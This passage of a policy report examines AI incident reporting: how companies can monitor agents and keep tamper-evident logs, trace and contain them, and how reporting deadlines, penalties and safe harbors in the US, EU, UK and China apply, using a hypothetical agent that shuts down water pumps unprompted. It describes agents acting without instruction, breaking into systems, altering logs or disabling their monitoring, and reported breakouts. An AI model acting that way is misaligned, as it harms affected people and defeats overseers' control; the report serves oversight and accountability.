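NSA (2026) gives three examples of control incidents: network activity that bypasses restrictions, the movement of sensitive data to unauthorised systems, and the compromise of a system through a vulnerability. All three leave traces outside the model, in network traffic, file transfers and login records, so a company can look for them without understanding why the model acted as it did. Incidents outside the cyber domain are harder to spot. For example, a form submitted to a government website looks like ordinary web traffic unless somebody compares it with the task the model was given.

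Thousands of agents generate more activity than people can review. According to Johnson, Chris Painter, president of the evaluator METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests because there is so much data. The guidance warns against relying on AI monitors alone. A monitoring model may share the blind spots of the model it monitors, particularly if the same company trained both.

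Adding human reviewers does not by itself solve the problem, because nearly all the alarms they review may be false. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions, ten of which contain a real incident, and its monitor catches 90% of the real incidents but wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand. Reviewers then receive nine real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If the company makes the monitor less sensitive to reduce their workload, it will miss more incidents. Fixed technical rules, such as an alarm for any connection to an unapproved address, can help because they don't require anyone to judge the agent's purpose.

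The fourth practice is to validate and secure the monitors. If a monitor raises no alarm for a month, either nothing happened or the monitor may have stopped working. Without testing, a company would discover that failure only after an incident. Companies can check by staging harmless violations and counting how many the monitor catches. They also need to keep the monitor on separate systems, with credentials that the agents cannot use.

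### Logs that can serve as evidence

A log is a time-stamped record of what a system did. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) reports that CISA wants federal agencies to plan their logging around whether they can use the logs when an attack hits. Even a large archive can be unusable if the clocks on different machines disagree or the company has already deleted the relevant week. The Philadelphia tip went undetected for around two months, so a company that kept its logs for only 30 days would have had nothing left to examine.

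For an AI agent, a usable record has to include:

- the instructions it received and the documents or web pages it read;
- the model's outputs, with the exact model version;
- each call to a tool, such as a command, a web request or an email;
- the account or key it used for each call;
- the records of the host machine and the network gateway.

The material the agent read is easy to overlook. Without it, an investigator cannot rule out that an attacker hid a command in a web page. Such a command would make the action count as instructed under the federal definition.

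An agent with broad access might also alter its own logs, deliberately or while tidying up files. The basic protection is to send each entry immediately to a separate store that accepts new entries but no changes. A company can add a hash chain, which uses a mathematical function to compute a short fingerprint from each entry and the fingerprint before it: *h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ), where *e*ₙ is the new entry, *H* is the function and *h*ₙ is the new fingerprint. If somebody changes entry 500, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. The company must keep the latest fingerprint somewhere else, or an intruder could recompute the whole chain to hide a change. A hash chain also can't detect an entry that was false when first written, or an action that no system logged.

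### Tracing an action to one agent

If a utility finds a strange command in its records, an investigator would trace it to the account that sent it, then to the network address, and then to the machine using that address at that second. The machine's records should identify the agent session, and the session record should show the model version, the tool call and the instructions. If the times match at every step, the investigator can say which agent acted and whether anyone told it to.

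Shared accounts often break this chain. If forty agents use the same key to reach a service, the service's log shows only the key, not which agent used it. Saul (2026), who runs a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to catalogue all of an AI system's non-human identities before an incident. These include API keys (the codes by which programs identify themselves), service accounts and delegation tokens, which let one program act on another's behalf. Delegation can also hide which agent acted. If a main agent splits a task among sub-agents that all use its token, the log records the main agent instead of the sub-agent that did the work. If an agent uses a password it has found, the log may record an employee who was not involved.

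Some security measures can also destroy evidence. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure, meaning machines that a company deletes after each task so that an agent cannot leave anything behind. The machine's logs disappear with it unless the company has copied them elsewhere. Investigators also cannot count on rerunning the task to see what happened, because the same model given the same instructions may act differently the second time.

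An agent is hardest to trace when it runs on an open-weight model on somebody's own computer. No developer has a transcript, and the trail may end at a rented server. Victims can often establish that automated software attacked them without learning which model it used. A reporting form should therefore let reporters enter "unknown" for the model, and those who name one should be able to state how confident they are.

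NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, and listed monitoring, evidence collection and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work.

### Stopping the agent and starting again

Responders have to contain the agent without losing the evidence. Switching off a machine stops the agent but may erase the machine's memory, so a team with a few minutes to spare may prefer to cut the network connection and copy the machine's state first. If the agent controls a pump, the team should contain it without waiting for the copy. Saul recommends preparing a single decision tree for containment that sets out what staff can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing.

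The agencies call for automatic ways to block or end an agent's activity, and for a written policy that links defined scenarios to responses. Under the seventh practice, the company verifies and strengthens containment before agents resume. Johnson notes that, under the guidance, staff should tell senior executives the risks, and the executives should then take part personally in decisions to pause or restart a project. This makes it harder for a company to treat a restart as a routine engineering matter, and it means that a named person knew about the incident.

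### How long notice has taken

The time between an event and its report includes the time the company takes to detect the event and the time it then takes to tell someone. Almost all of the delay in the Philadelphia case came before detection, and Anthropic told the police within roughly two weeks of finding the tip. OpenAI went a month without telling the Australian government after it had detected the event.

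Most reporting laws limit only how long a company can wait to report an incident after discovering it or forming a reasonable belief that it occurred. A company that took two months to detect a reportable incident could still meet every AI reporting deadline discussed below, but it would miss all of them if it then waited another month to report. Starting the clock at discovery is fair in that companies cannot report what they do not know, but it gives them little reason to look hard. A regulator could correct for this by asking for three dates in every report: when the event happened, when the company first had a sign of it, and when it confirmed the cause. Long gaps between the first two would point to weak monitoring even if every report arrived on time.

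The eighth practice, coordinating with affected parties, should have a shorter deadline than any report to a government. A company whose server an agent has entered can change its passwords within the hour, but only if someone tells it about the intrusion. The official report can follow once the facts are clearer.

### Recipients and deadlines

The industry presentation *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) distinguishes reporting from information sharing. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society to learn from one another. A report is a formal notice to a designated authority about a qualifying incident. The table covers formal reports, including those required by the cybersecurity rules that would apply to an infrastructure operator.

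| Rule | Recipient | Deadline | What starts the clock | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | Discovering the incident, or the imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred, according to the governor's announcement | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations, for large developers |
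| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious and irreversible infrastructure disruption | Becoming aware of the serious incident | Set by national law |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other listed harms | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | None under the Code; for breaching the Act, up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
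| US CIRCIA, not yet in force | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | Reasonably believing that an incident occurred, or paying | No set fine; subpoena, then a civil suit |
| EU NIS2 Directive | National cyber response team or authority | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | Becoming aware of a significant incident | Maximum of at least €10 million or 2% of turnover for essential operators |
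| UK NIS Regulations 2018 | The sector's regulator | 72 hours | Becoming aware of a significant incident | Up to £17 million |
| China's cybersecurity incident measures | The sector's supervising department and the police | 1 hour for infrastructure operators; 4 hours for most other network operators, who report to the provincial cyberspace office | Discovering a "relatively major" or worse incident | Set by the Cybersecurity Law and related laws |

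Illinois will add a further state report from January 2027 under SB 315, which sets its own recipient and timetable.

The British and Chinese entries are network rules that apply to an AI incident only if it also disrupts or compromises a computer system, so neither would have covered a bogus visa application. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would require a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72, which would bring British operators close to the EU's timetable.

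China's one-hour limit is the strictest in the table. It suits a government that wants to direct the response itself, but after an hour an operator can report little more than that something has failed. California's 15-day limit leaves time for a considered account, but by then the same fault may have occurred at other sites. The staged European model seems the better compromise, because it requires a short early warning first and an explanation later.

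### CIRCIA is still waiting

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is the main US attempt to get infrastructure operators to report incidents promptly. Congress set the 72-hour and 24-hour limits in the statute but left CISA to decide who must report and which incidents count. Operators have no duty to report under the act until a final rule takes effect.

CISA proposed its incident reporting rule in April 2024, in *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024). More than two years later, CISA was aiming to finalize the rule by September, after a funding lapse at Homeland Security had delayed meetings with industry, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). CISA sent the rule to the White House on 1 October, Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at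 the White House* (2026) reported. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, from the law firm Wiley, treated this stage as industry's last chance to press for changes. The rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

Even if the government had published the rule the next day, it would probably not have bound anyone at the start of 2027. Major federal rules normally take effect at least 60 days after publication, so the earliest likely date was 10 January. Until the rule takes effect, reporting to CISA under CIRCIA is voluntary, though an operator may have other duties.

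Which organizations must report is still undecided. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) describes the duties as reaching "a broad swath" of owners and operators in the sixteen sectors. The 2024 proposal would have included water systems that serve more than 3,300 people. A higher cut-off would spare more small utilities the work of reporting, but they are also the least likely to detect an intrusion without help.

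Operators complain mostly about duplication. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), a utility can owe several federal agencies a report on one incident, each with its own deadline and definition of an incident. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements. The statute limits duplication by letting an operator skip the CISA report if it gives another federal agency substantially similar information on a similar timeline, and that agency has an agreement with CISA to share it. A developer's report to California would not qualify because the exception covers only reports to federal agencies.

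### Europe has postponed its high-risk rules

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used as safety components in water, gas and electricity supply. It is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and machinery.

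The postponement affects Article 73 indirectly. The article is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. In practice, a provider therefore has no Article 73 report to file in January 2027. The duties on general-purpose models are unaffected, so the company that trains a model may have to report an incident while the company that adapts it for a waterworks does not.

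### What a report must contain

California's statute requires an incident report to include only four things: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether internal use of the model was involved. A developer can write such a report in an afternoon, but it gives little information to anyone who wants to learn from the incident. Because the list omits the date of discovery, the state also cannot tell from these four items whether the developer met its 15-day deadline.

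Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has proposed standard components for a mandatory incident-reporting regime: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data about the system, the people and organisations affected, and the context of the incident. If every agency used the same components, analysts could count incidents across sectors, which is rarely possible with free-text statements.

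The European Commission published a draft reporting template for Article 73 along with its guidance in September 2025. The Code of Practice sets out its own contents. A signatory has to give:

- the start and end dates of the incident, or its best estimate of them;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events that led to it;
- the model involved and the evidence of its involvement;
- what the company has done or intends to do, and what it recommends that authorities do;
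- an analysis of the root cause, including the model's outputs and the failure of any safeguards.

The first report does not have to contain all of this. The signatory sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Operators describe the attack on CISA's form. Mascellino reported that in November the agency added detail based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. This detail helps defenders recognise the same method elsewhere. Defenders can learn from the technique how an intruder got in, but not whether the intruder was a person, an AI agent following a person's orders or an AI agent acting alone. Any form used for AI incidents needs separate questions about who or what the intruder was, the model version and the permissions the agent held.

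### One incident at a waterworks

A hypothetical case shows how the deadlines work together. A water utility uses an agent built on a frontier model to plan its maintenance. At 09:00 on Monday 4 January 2027, the agent shuts down the pumps, although nobody told it to, causing a pressure surge that seriously injures two people. Staff restart the pumps by hand that afternoon and blame a faulty controller.

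On Thursday 7 January at 09:00 an engineer notices that the stop command came from the agent's account, and the utility calls the developer. On Saturday 9 January at 09:00 the developer confirms from its own records that the model issued the command without any instruction. The developer has more than $500 million in revenue, offers the model in California and New York, and has signed the EU Code.

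If the utility is American, these deadlines follow:

| Filer and duty | Clock starts 4 January | Clock starts 7 January | Clock starts 9 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility: public notice of a drinking-water emergency, 24 hours | 5 January, 09:00 | – | – |
| Utility: CIRCIA, if it were in force, 72 hours | 7 January, 09:00 | 10 January, 09:00 | 12 January, 09:00 |
| Developer: New York, 72 hours | – | 10 January, 09:00 | 12 January, 09:00 |
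| Developer: California, if danger is still imminent, 24 hours | – | 8 January, 09:00 | 10 January, 09:00 |
| Developer: California, otherwise, 15 days | – | 22 January | 24 January |

Existing federal rules require the utility to give the drinking-water notice if the stoppage could seriously harm public health. The deadline for that notice runs from the start of the emergency, whatever the cause. For CIRCIA, the natural starting date is 7 January, when the utility has grounds to believe that something other than a broken controller was responsible. The 4 January column would apply only if staff had suspected a cyber cause from the start.

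In New York, the developer could argue that the clock started on 9 January, when it determined the cause. The first version of the state's law would have made this argument harder, because it also started the clock when a company learned facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief". A cautious developer would count from the utility's phone call, because filing a short report that later needs correcting is less risky than arguing with the attorney general over what "determine" means.

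Whether California's 24-hour duty applies depends on what happens after the call. If the utility disconnects the agent, the danger at that site has passed. But if the developer finds the same agent running at twenty other waterworks, the danger could be imminent again.

If the utility is European, the operator's timetable becomes stricter and the developer gains a third regulator:

| Filer and duty | Clock starts 4 January | Clock starts 7 January | Clock starts 9 January |
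|---|---|---|---|
| Utility: NIS2 early warning, 24 hours | 5 January, 09:00 | 8 January, 09:00 | 10 January, 09:00 |
| Utility: NIS2 notification, 72 hours | 7 January, 09:00 | 10 January, 09:00 | 12 January, 09:00 |
| Utility: NIS2 final report, one month after a notification filed on the last day | 7 February | 10 February | 12 February |
| Developer: Code, infrastructure disruption, 2 days | – | 9 January | 11 January |
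| Developer: Code, serious harm to health, 15 days | – | 22 January | 24 January |
| Provider: Article 73, infrastructure disruption, 2 days, if it applied | – | 9 January | 11 January |
| Provider: Article 73, serious harm to health, 15 days, if it applied | – | 22 January | 24 January |

These are plain calendar dates. Under EU rules on counting time, a deadline set in days that falls on a weekend can move to the next working day.

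NIS2's definition of an incident includes events that compromise the availability of services running on network and information systems. A regulator could therefore say that the utility was aware of a significant incident on Monday, when its control system stopped the pumps, even though nobody yet suspected the agent. On that view, the early warning was two days overdue by the time the engineer found the command. The utility would have done better to send a two-line warning on Monday and correct it later.

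The developer's two-day limit applies only to a disruption that is both serious and irreversible. Staff restarted the pumps within hours, so the 15-day limit for serious harm to health more likely applies. If the incident counts as resolved on 9 January, the Code's final report is due by 10 March. The developer must still file its American reports, because California's law does not limit the reporting duty to injuries in California.

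### The same facts twice, and other facts missing

In the American version, the developer reports the same event to at least California and New York, and the utility would also report it to CISA once CIRCIA applies. All of these reports give the date, the outage and the injuries. California's law allows the state to accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead, if that rule is at least as strict, but no such rule exists for AI developers. Until one does, the simplest improvement would be a common form and a shared incident number. Without the number, an agency that receives two reports might count two incidents, or fail to see that each report explains the other.

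Gaps in reporting are a more serious problem than duplicate reports. The utility knows when the pumps stopped, who was hurt and how long the repair took. The developer has the model version, the transcript and the list of other customers using the same agent, so neither can write a full report alone. The state laws' injury requirement also makes the developer's duty to report depend on facts it learns only if the utility mentions them. If the utility's engineer calls to complain about a strange command but doesn't mention that two people are in hospital, the developer could conclude in good faith that it has nothing to file.

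The utility, by contrast, would be asked on its federal form who or what was responsible, but the evidence is on the developer's servers. It may also be unclear whether CIRCIA applies. The law concerns events that jeopardise systems "without lawful authority", and the agent used a valid account that the utility had given it. A lawyer could argue that this was a malfunction and not a cyber incident.

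When the AI Act's high-risk rules take effect in December 2027, Article 26 will require a deployer such as the utility to inform the provider immediately of a serious incident, and then the authorities. This is the right order, but until then the two companies have only their contract to rely on. The industry framework in Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026) has providers and customers divide their responsibilities during preparation, before an incident occurs. The utility's contract would need to require each side to tell the other about any unexplained action or injury within hours, require the provider to preserve its logs on request, and allow each side to share the other's information with a regulator. A utility that buys a standard subscription has little power to demand such terms, so a legislature that wants complete reports would have to require the terms by law.

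## Getting companies to report candidly

A company that has detected an incident and gathered the facts may still prefer to share as little as possible. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach, then sent the news to a general public inbox. Definitions and deadlines determine what a company must report and when, but they have less effect on how much it volunteers, or on whether it reports at all when it thinks nobody will find out.

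A legislature can give companies an incentive to report AI incidents by making reporting mandatory and penalizing those that don't comply, or by leaving it voluntary and rewarding those that report openly.

### A model of the decision

Suppose that only the company knows about an incident. Reporting it costs *C*, which covers legal fees, engineers' time, lost customers and any lawsuits that follow. Reporting also brings a benefit *B*, such as help with a fix or a better relationship with the regulator. If the company stays silent, outsiders discover the incident with probability *p*. The company then pays a fine *F* and suffers other losses *R*, which include the publicity it hoped to avoid and the damage from having hidden the event. A company that cares only about money reports when

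*p* × (*F* + *R*) + *B* > *C*

On the left is the expected penalty for silence plus the benefit of reporting, and on the right is the cost of disclosure.

The starting fine in the table below, $1 million, is the most that California can charge a large developer per violation. The other numbers are invented for illustration. *B* is $2 million, *R* is $40 million and *C* is $20 million, except in the last row, where legal protection for companies that report cuts *C* to $12 million.

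| Policy | Chance of discovery | Fine | Penalty for silence plus benefit of reporting | Cost of disclosure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | $1 million | $6.1 million | $20 million | Silence |
| Fine ten times higher | 10% | $10 million | $7.0 million | $20 million | Silence |
| Discovery three times as likely | 30% | $1 million | $14.3 million | $20 million | Silence |
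| Discovery five times as likely | 50% | $1 million | $22.5 million | $20 million | Report |
| Discovery three times as likely, plus legal protection | 30% | $1 million | $14.3 million | $12 million | Report |

Raising the fine tenfold adds only $0.9 million to the left side, while each ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of discovery adds $4.1 million. The fine has less effect because it is a small part of what a company loses when it is caught, while a higher chance of discovery increases the expected value of the whole loss.

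A large enough fine would still get companies to report. With a 10% chance of discovery, the fine would have to exceed $140 million. The EU's maximum of 3% of global turnover would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in sales, which is more than enough. California's maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and a smaller percentage for larger developers.

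The model does not account for the many companies that obey a reporting law simply because it is the law. It also omits that a heavier fine can lower the chance of discovery, since it gives a company more reason to keep thin records or to run its investigation through lawyers, whose communications are often privileged.

The chance of discovery also varies greatly between incidents. An agent that breaks into another company's server leaves traces that the victim may find. If an agent disables its monitoring inside the developer's own network, there is no outside victim to notice, and the chance of discovery may be close to zero. No realistic fine would then deter the company from staying silent, so whether it reports depends on the benefit of filing, its leaders' conscience, or the possibility that an employee or auditor might speak up.

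### What other industries learned

Older safety fields have tried most of the possible combinations. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, sort reporting schemes along seven dimensions:

- the policy goal, either learning from incidents or holding someone accountable;
- who sends and who receives the reports;
- the type of incident: safety, security or rights;
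- how far the danger had developed, from a latent hazard to actual harm;
- whether reporting is mandatory;
- whether reporters are named, confidential or anonymous;
- what the recipient does afterwards.

They applied this framework to nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Few schemes pursued both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. People share more with a body that cannot punish them, but such a body cannot hold anyone to account.

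Aviation has the best-known learning scheme. Pilots, controllers and other staff send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had NASA run the system because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA cannot use the reports for enforcement, with certain exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

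Under the FAA's policy, a pilot who files a report within ten days can avoid the penalty for a violation, though the FAA can still find that the violation occurred. The penalty is waived only if the violation was inadvertent, did not involve a crime or an accident, and was the pilot's first in five years. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude therefore has a reason to report it even if no controller noticed.

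Two million reports show that people use the scheme, but researchers need an independent count of incidents to measure how many go unreported. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the FAA's reporting systems. That rate is high, but a bird strike is rarely anyone's fault, so people lose almost nothing by reporting one. An AI developer would find it much harder to admit that it had lost control of an agent.

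US railroads copied the aviation scheme with poor results. Their programme was also confidential and run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. A neutral host and a promise of confidentiality make reporting less risky, but companies also have to get something useful back.

Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would suit AI. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share the technical details needed to learn from a failure. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. A regulator that works as closely with AI companies as the FAA does with airlines might also end up serving their interests.

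Companies file more reports when the law requires them to. About 90% of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) central database come from medical device manufacturers with a legal duty to file, according to an analysis that Wei and Heim cite. The FDA says it receives over two million device reports a year. Hospitals had no such federal duty in 1986, when Congress's auditors found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Hospitals were also less likely to report a problem the more serious it was.

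Cybersecurity provides a rare direct measurement of under-reporting. After FBI agents secretly got into the Hive ransomware gang's systems in 2022, they could see whom it had attacked. FBI director Christopher Wray said in January 2023 that only about 20% of the victims had reported to law enforcement. The victims had done nothing wrong, and the FBI could have given them decryption keys.

Compulsory reporting can also change behaviour before an incident. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. The laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies took more care. But some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report these breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints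 about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

Car manufacturers similarly exploited vague wording. When federal safety investigators asked for documents about defects, manufacturers gave misleading answers or denied that a problem concerned safety. One later recalled cars for the faults it had denied. An AI developer judging whether a deception shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk has at least as much room to argue.

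### Anonymity works better for people than for companies

Fear of being identified is one of the main reasons individuals don't report, and Wei and Heim note that it persists even in anonymous schemes, where only the reporter knows who filed. Anonymity also prevents investigators from asking the reporter follow-up questions. Confidentiality, where the recipient knows the reporter's name but keeps it secret, allows follow-up questions but requires more trust from the reporter.

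Anonymity would protect AI companies much less than it protects pilots. The aviation scheme covers a huge number of pilots, so a report without a name could have come from any of them. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a description of a model's abilities and the test being run may identify the developer. An agency that wants candid company reports has to limit what others can do with them, because it can't reliably hide who wrote them.

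Reports from the public raise the chance of discovery, though a government hotline alone may not raise it much. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a public authority. To use such complaints, governments would need a law requiring AI companies to accept them from outsiders and pass on the serious ones.

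### Combining mandatory and voluntary reports

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, proposed a hybrid scheme in 2024 that combines mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Several agencies would run their own systems but collect data to a common standard, which Wei and Heim call a "federated" regime. Each type of report makes up for a weakness in the others. A company may leave out what the law doesn't require, an engineer may know about near misses that never reached management, and a member of the public may be the first to see the harm.

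The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit policy group, has proposed a voluntary hub for AI incident reports. Such a hub can open without a new statute and accept reports of incidents that no law defines. But it has less influence than a legal requirement over companies that do not want to report. Panellists at an event described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) repeatedly named misaligned incentives and liability structures as a gap in AI governance.

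A purely voluntary hub has two incentive problems. First, the reporting company bears the whole burden, while its competitors also benefit from the lessons. Second, the most open company looks the most dangerous because it has the longest list of incidents. If customers or officials compare companies by the number of reports, they will punish the ones that search hardest for incidents.

It is probably best to require companies to report a short list of factual events, such as an AI agent entering a third party's system, and to invite protected voluntary reports of near misses, which are far more numerous. In one hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A penalty for failing to report near misses would be hard to enforce, since outsiders seldom see them.

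Different offices should receive the two kinds of report, but a single contact point could still spare companies some work. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center, for example, takes reports of spills, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and routes each to the right agency. A similar center for AI would need a rule against forwarding protected near-miss reports to enforcement staff, or companies would soon stop sending them.

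### The accord, the warning and the November advice

The federal government tried three approaches in the autumn of 2026, starting with a voluntary promise. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes what the leaders of six AI companies agreed to when they signed the White House accord on 29 September. Companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

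1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

Under the first layer's clause on incidents, companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. But Mascellino's account includes no requirement to tell the government when a model does so. The findings go to the board. An external auditor could considerably raise the chance of discovery, but only if it were free to speak to someone outside the company.

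The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it morally binding and its text says some of the measures might eventually become law. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the signatories had already adopted several of the measures, and that OpenAI's isolation controls had not stopped the Hugging Face breach. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

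On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department about the bogus visa applications, and on 9 October it published a report on several incidents. The same day, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), the Super Intelligence Force declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" or face unspecified consequences. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), citing an Axios story, reports that the Force described disclosure as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step but gave no enforcement mechanism or penalty.

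The timing of the threat probably weakened the message. The applications dated from May and August, so officials had reason to ask about the delay. But Anthropic had itself reported the episode, and other companies could see that a public threat followed within a day. Companies would also find it hard to include a threat with no stated penalty or legal basis in the calculation above. Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts.

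The warning reflected a preference for existing liability law over new regulation. Eastland attributes this view to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. It is unclear whether that law fits AI incidents. The main federal hacking statute requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and when an agent acts by itself there may be no such person. Few precedents settle how careful a developer has to be, or how to divide liability between the developer and the user. A company deciding whether to report might not be liable, but its lawyers cannot promise that, and a detailed admission could become the basis for a test case.

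At the Force's 12 November meeting, members considered how infrastructure operators could report without worrying about legal consequences, but the Reuters account relayed by EconoTimes mentions no adopted rule or new legal protection.

Emergent goes further in its post, reporting that officials advised agencies to explicitly limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, for AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. The officials reportedly said that earlier standards for regulatory action might be outdated and were discouraging companies from sharing information. The post is a weak basis for a compliance decision. Emergent is a software vendor, and it dates the announcement to 14 November but describes a Thursday meeting, which fits the 12 November date that Reuters gave. Emergent and Reuters also differ over whether the protection would cover AI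 developers or infrastructure operators.

Even if Emergent has the details right, the advice offers limited protection. Agencies can decline to follow it or change their minds. The government usually has five years to seek a civil fine, so a company that reported in March 2027 could face a case in 2028 unless the protection still covered the report. The advice also does not bind states, private plaintiffs or foreign regulators, and California sued OpenAI four days after the 12 November meeting.

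Infrastructure operators may soon lose an older protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from liability for certain kinds of monitoring and for sharing technical signs of a cyberattack. EconoTimes reports that it is due to lapse on 11 December 2026. If Congress lets it lapse, operators will face greater legal risk when they disclose incidents, just as the Force asks them to disclose more. In April, financial firms at a roundtable described by the US Treasury (2026) had already asked for more consistent reporting expectations across agencies and clearer guidance on which incidents to report.

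### Safe harbor and accountability

A safe harbor is a legal promise to waive or reduce penalties for what a company reports. The best argument for one is that companies will otherwise leave out the details an agency needs to learn from a failure, namely the control that failed, the warnings that staff missed and the decisions that made things worse. A plaintiff's lawyer would treat an engineer's account of these as an admission of fault, so without protection the company's own lawyers will reduce it to a date and a few general sentences, which is all that California's form requires.

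The argument against waiving liability for companies that report incidents is that companies take care partly because carelessness is expensive. If reporting removed liability, a developer could run a risky test, report promptly when an agent escaped, and leave the victim to pay for the damage. The September accord relies on companies to police themselves, so liability is one of the few outside pressures left.

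Lawmakers can answer much of this objection by protecting the report but not the underlying facts. CIRCIA, the 2022 law on cyber incident reports, takes this approach. It keeps a report out of evidence in court and generally bars regulators from basing enforcement on information they obtained only through the report. A victim can still sue, and an agency can still act on evidence it gets elsewhere.

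The best argument against a safe harbor is that keeping both the incident report and the developer's logs secret would deny some victims their only evidence. If an AI agent wrecks a small company's server, the company may not know which developer to sue, and the proof is in that developer's logs. The safe harbor should therefore protect a developer only if it tells the people affected, preserves its logs and hands them over when a court orders it. A developer that misleads the agency or leaves out a known victim should lose the protection.

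Prosecutors need an exception as well. The aviation scheme denies protection for crimes and accidents, and an AI scheme could deny it for knowing violations and events that seriously injure somebody. Companies will object, correctly, that candour matters most in the worst incidents, but outsiders are likely to discover those incidents anyway, so a company has less to gain by staying silent. Export-control enforcement offers a milder model, in which a company that discloses its own violation can earn a lower penalty but not immunity.

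### Keeping reports out of the public record

Public-records laws let journalists and citizens request government documents. California's SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports from the state's public-records law, and CIRCIA exempts cyber incident reports from the federal one. The practical argument for secrecy is that a candid report may describe a weakness that attackers could use elsewhere, and that competitors would also want to read it.

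Secrecy also protects officials who fail to act on a warning. The public did not learn of the 2026 breakouts through mandatory filings, so a scheme that moved voluntary disclosures into confidential files could leave people knowing less. California's annual summary will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. Under a better rule, the agency would keep each report confidential until the company had fixed the weakness or a set deadline had passed, then publish an edited account. The account should name the company whenever outsiders suffered harm. For near misses, the agency can leave the name out, although readers may guess it.

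### Protecting employees who speak up

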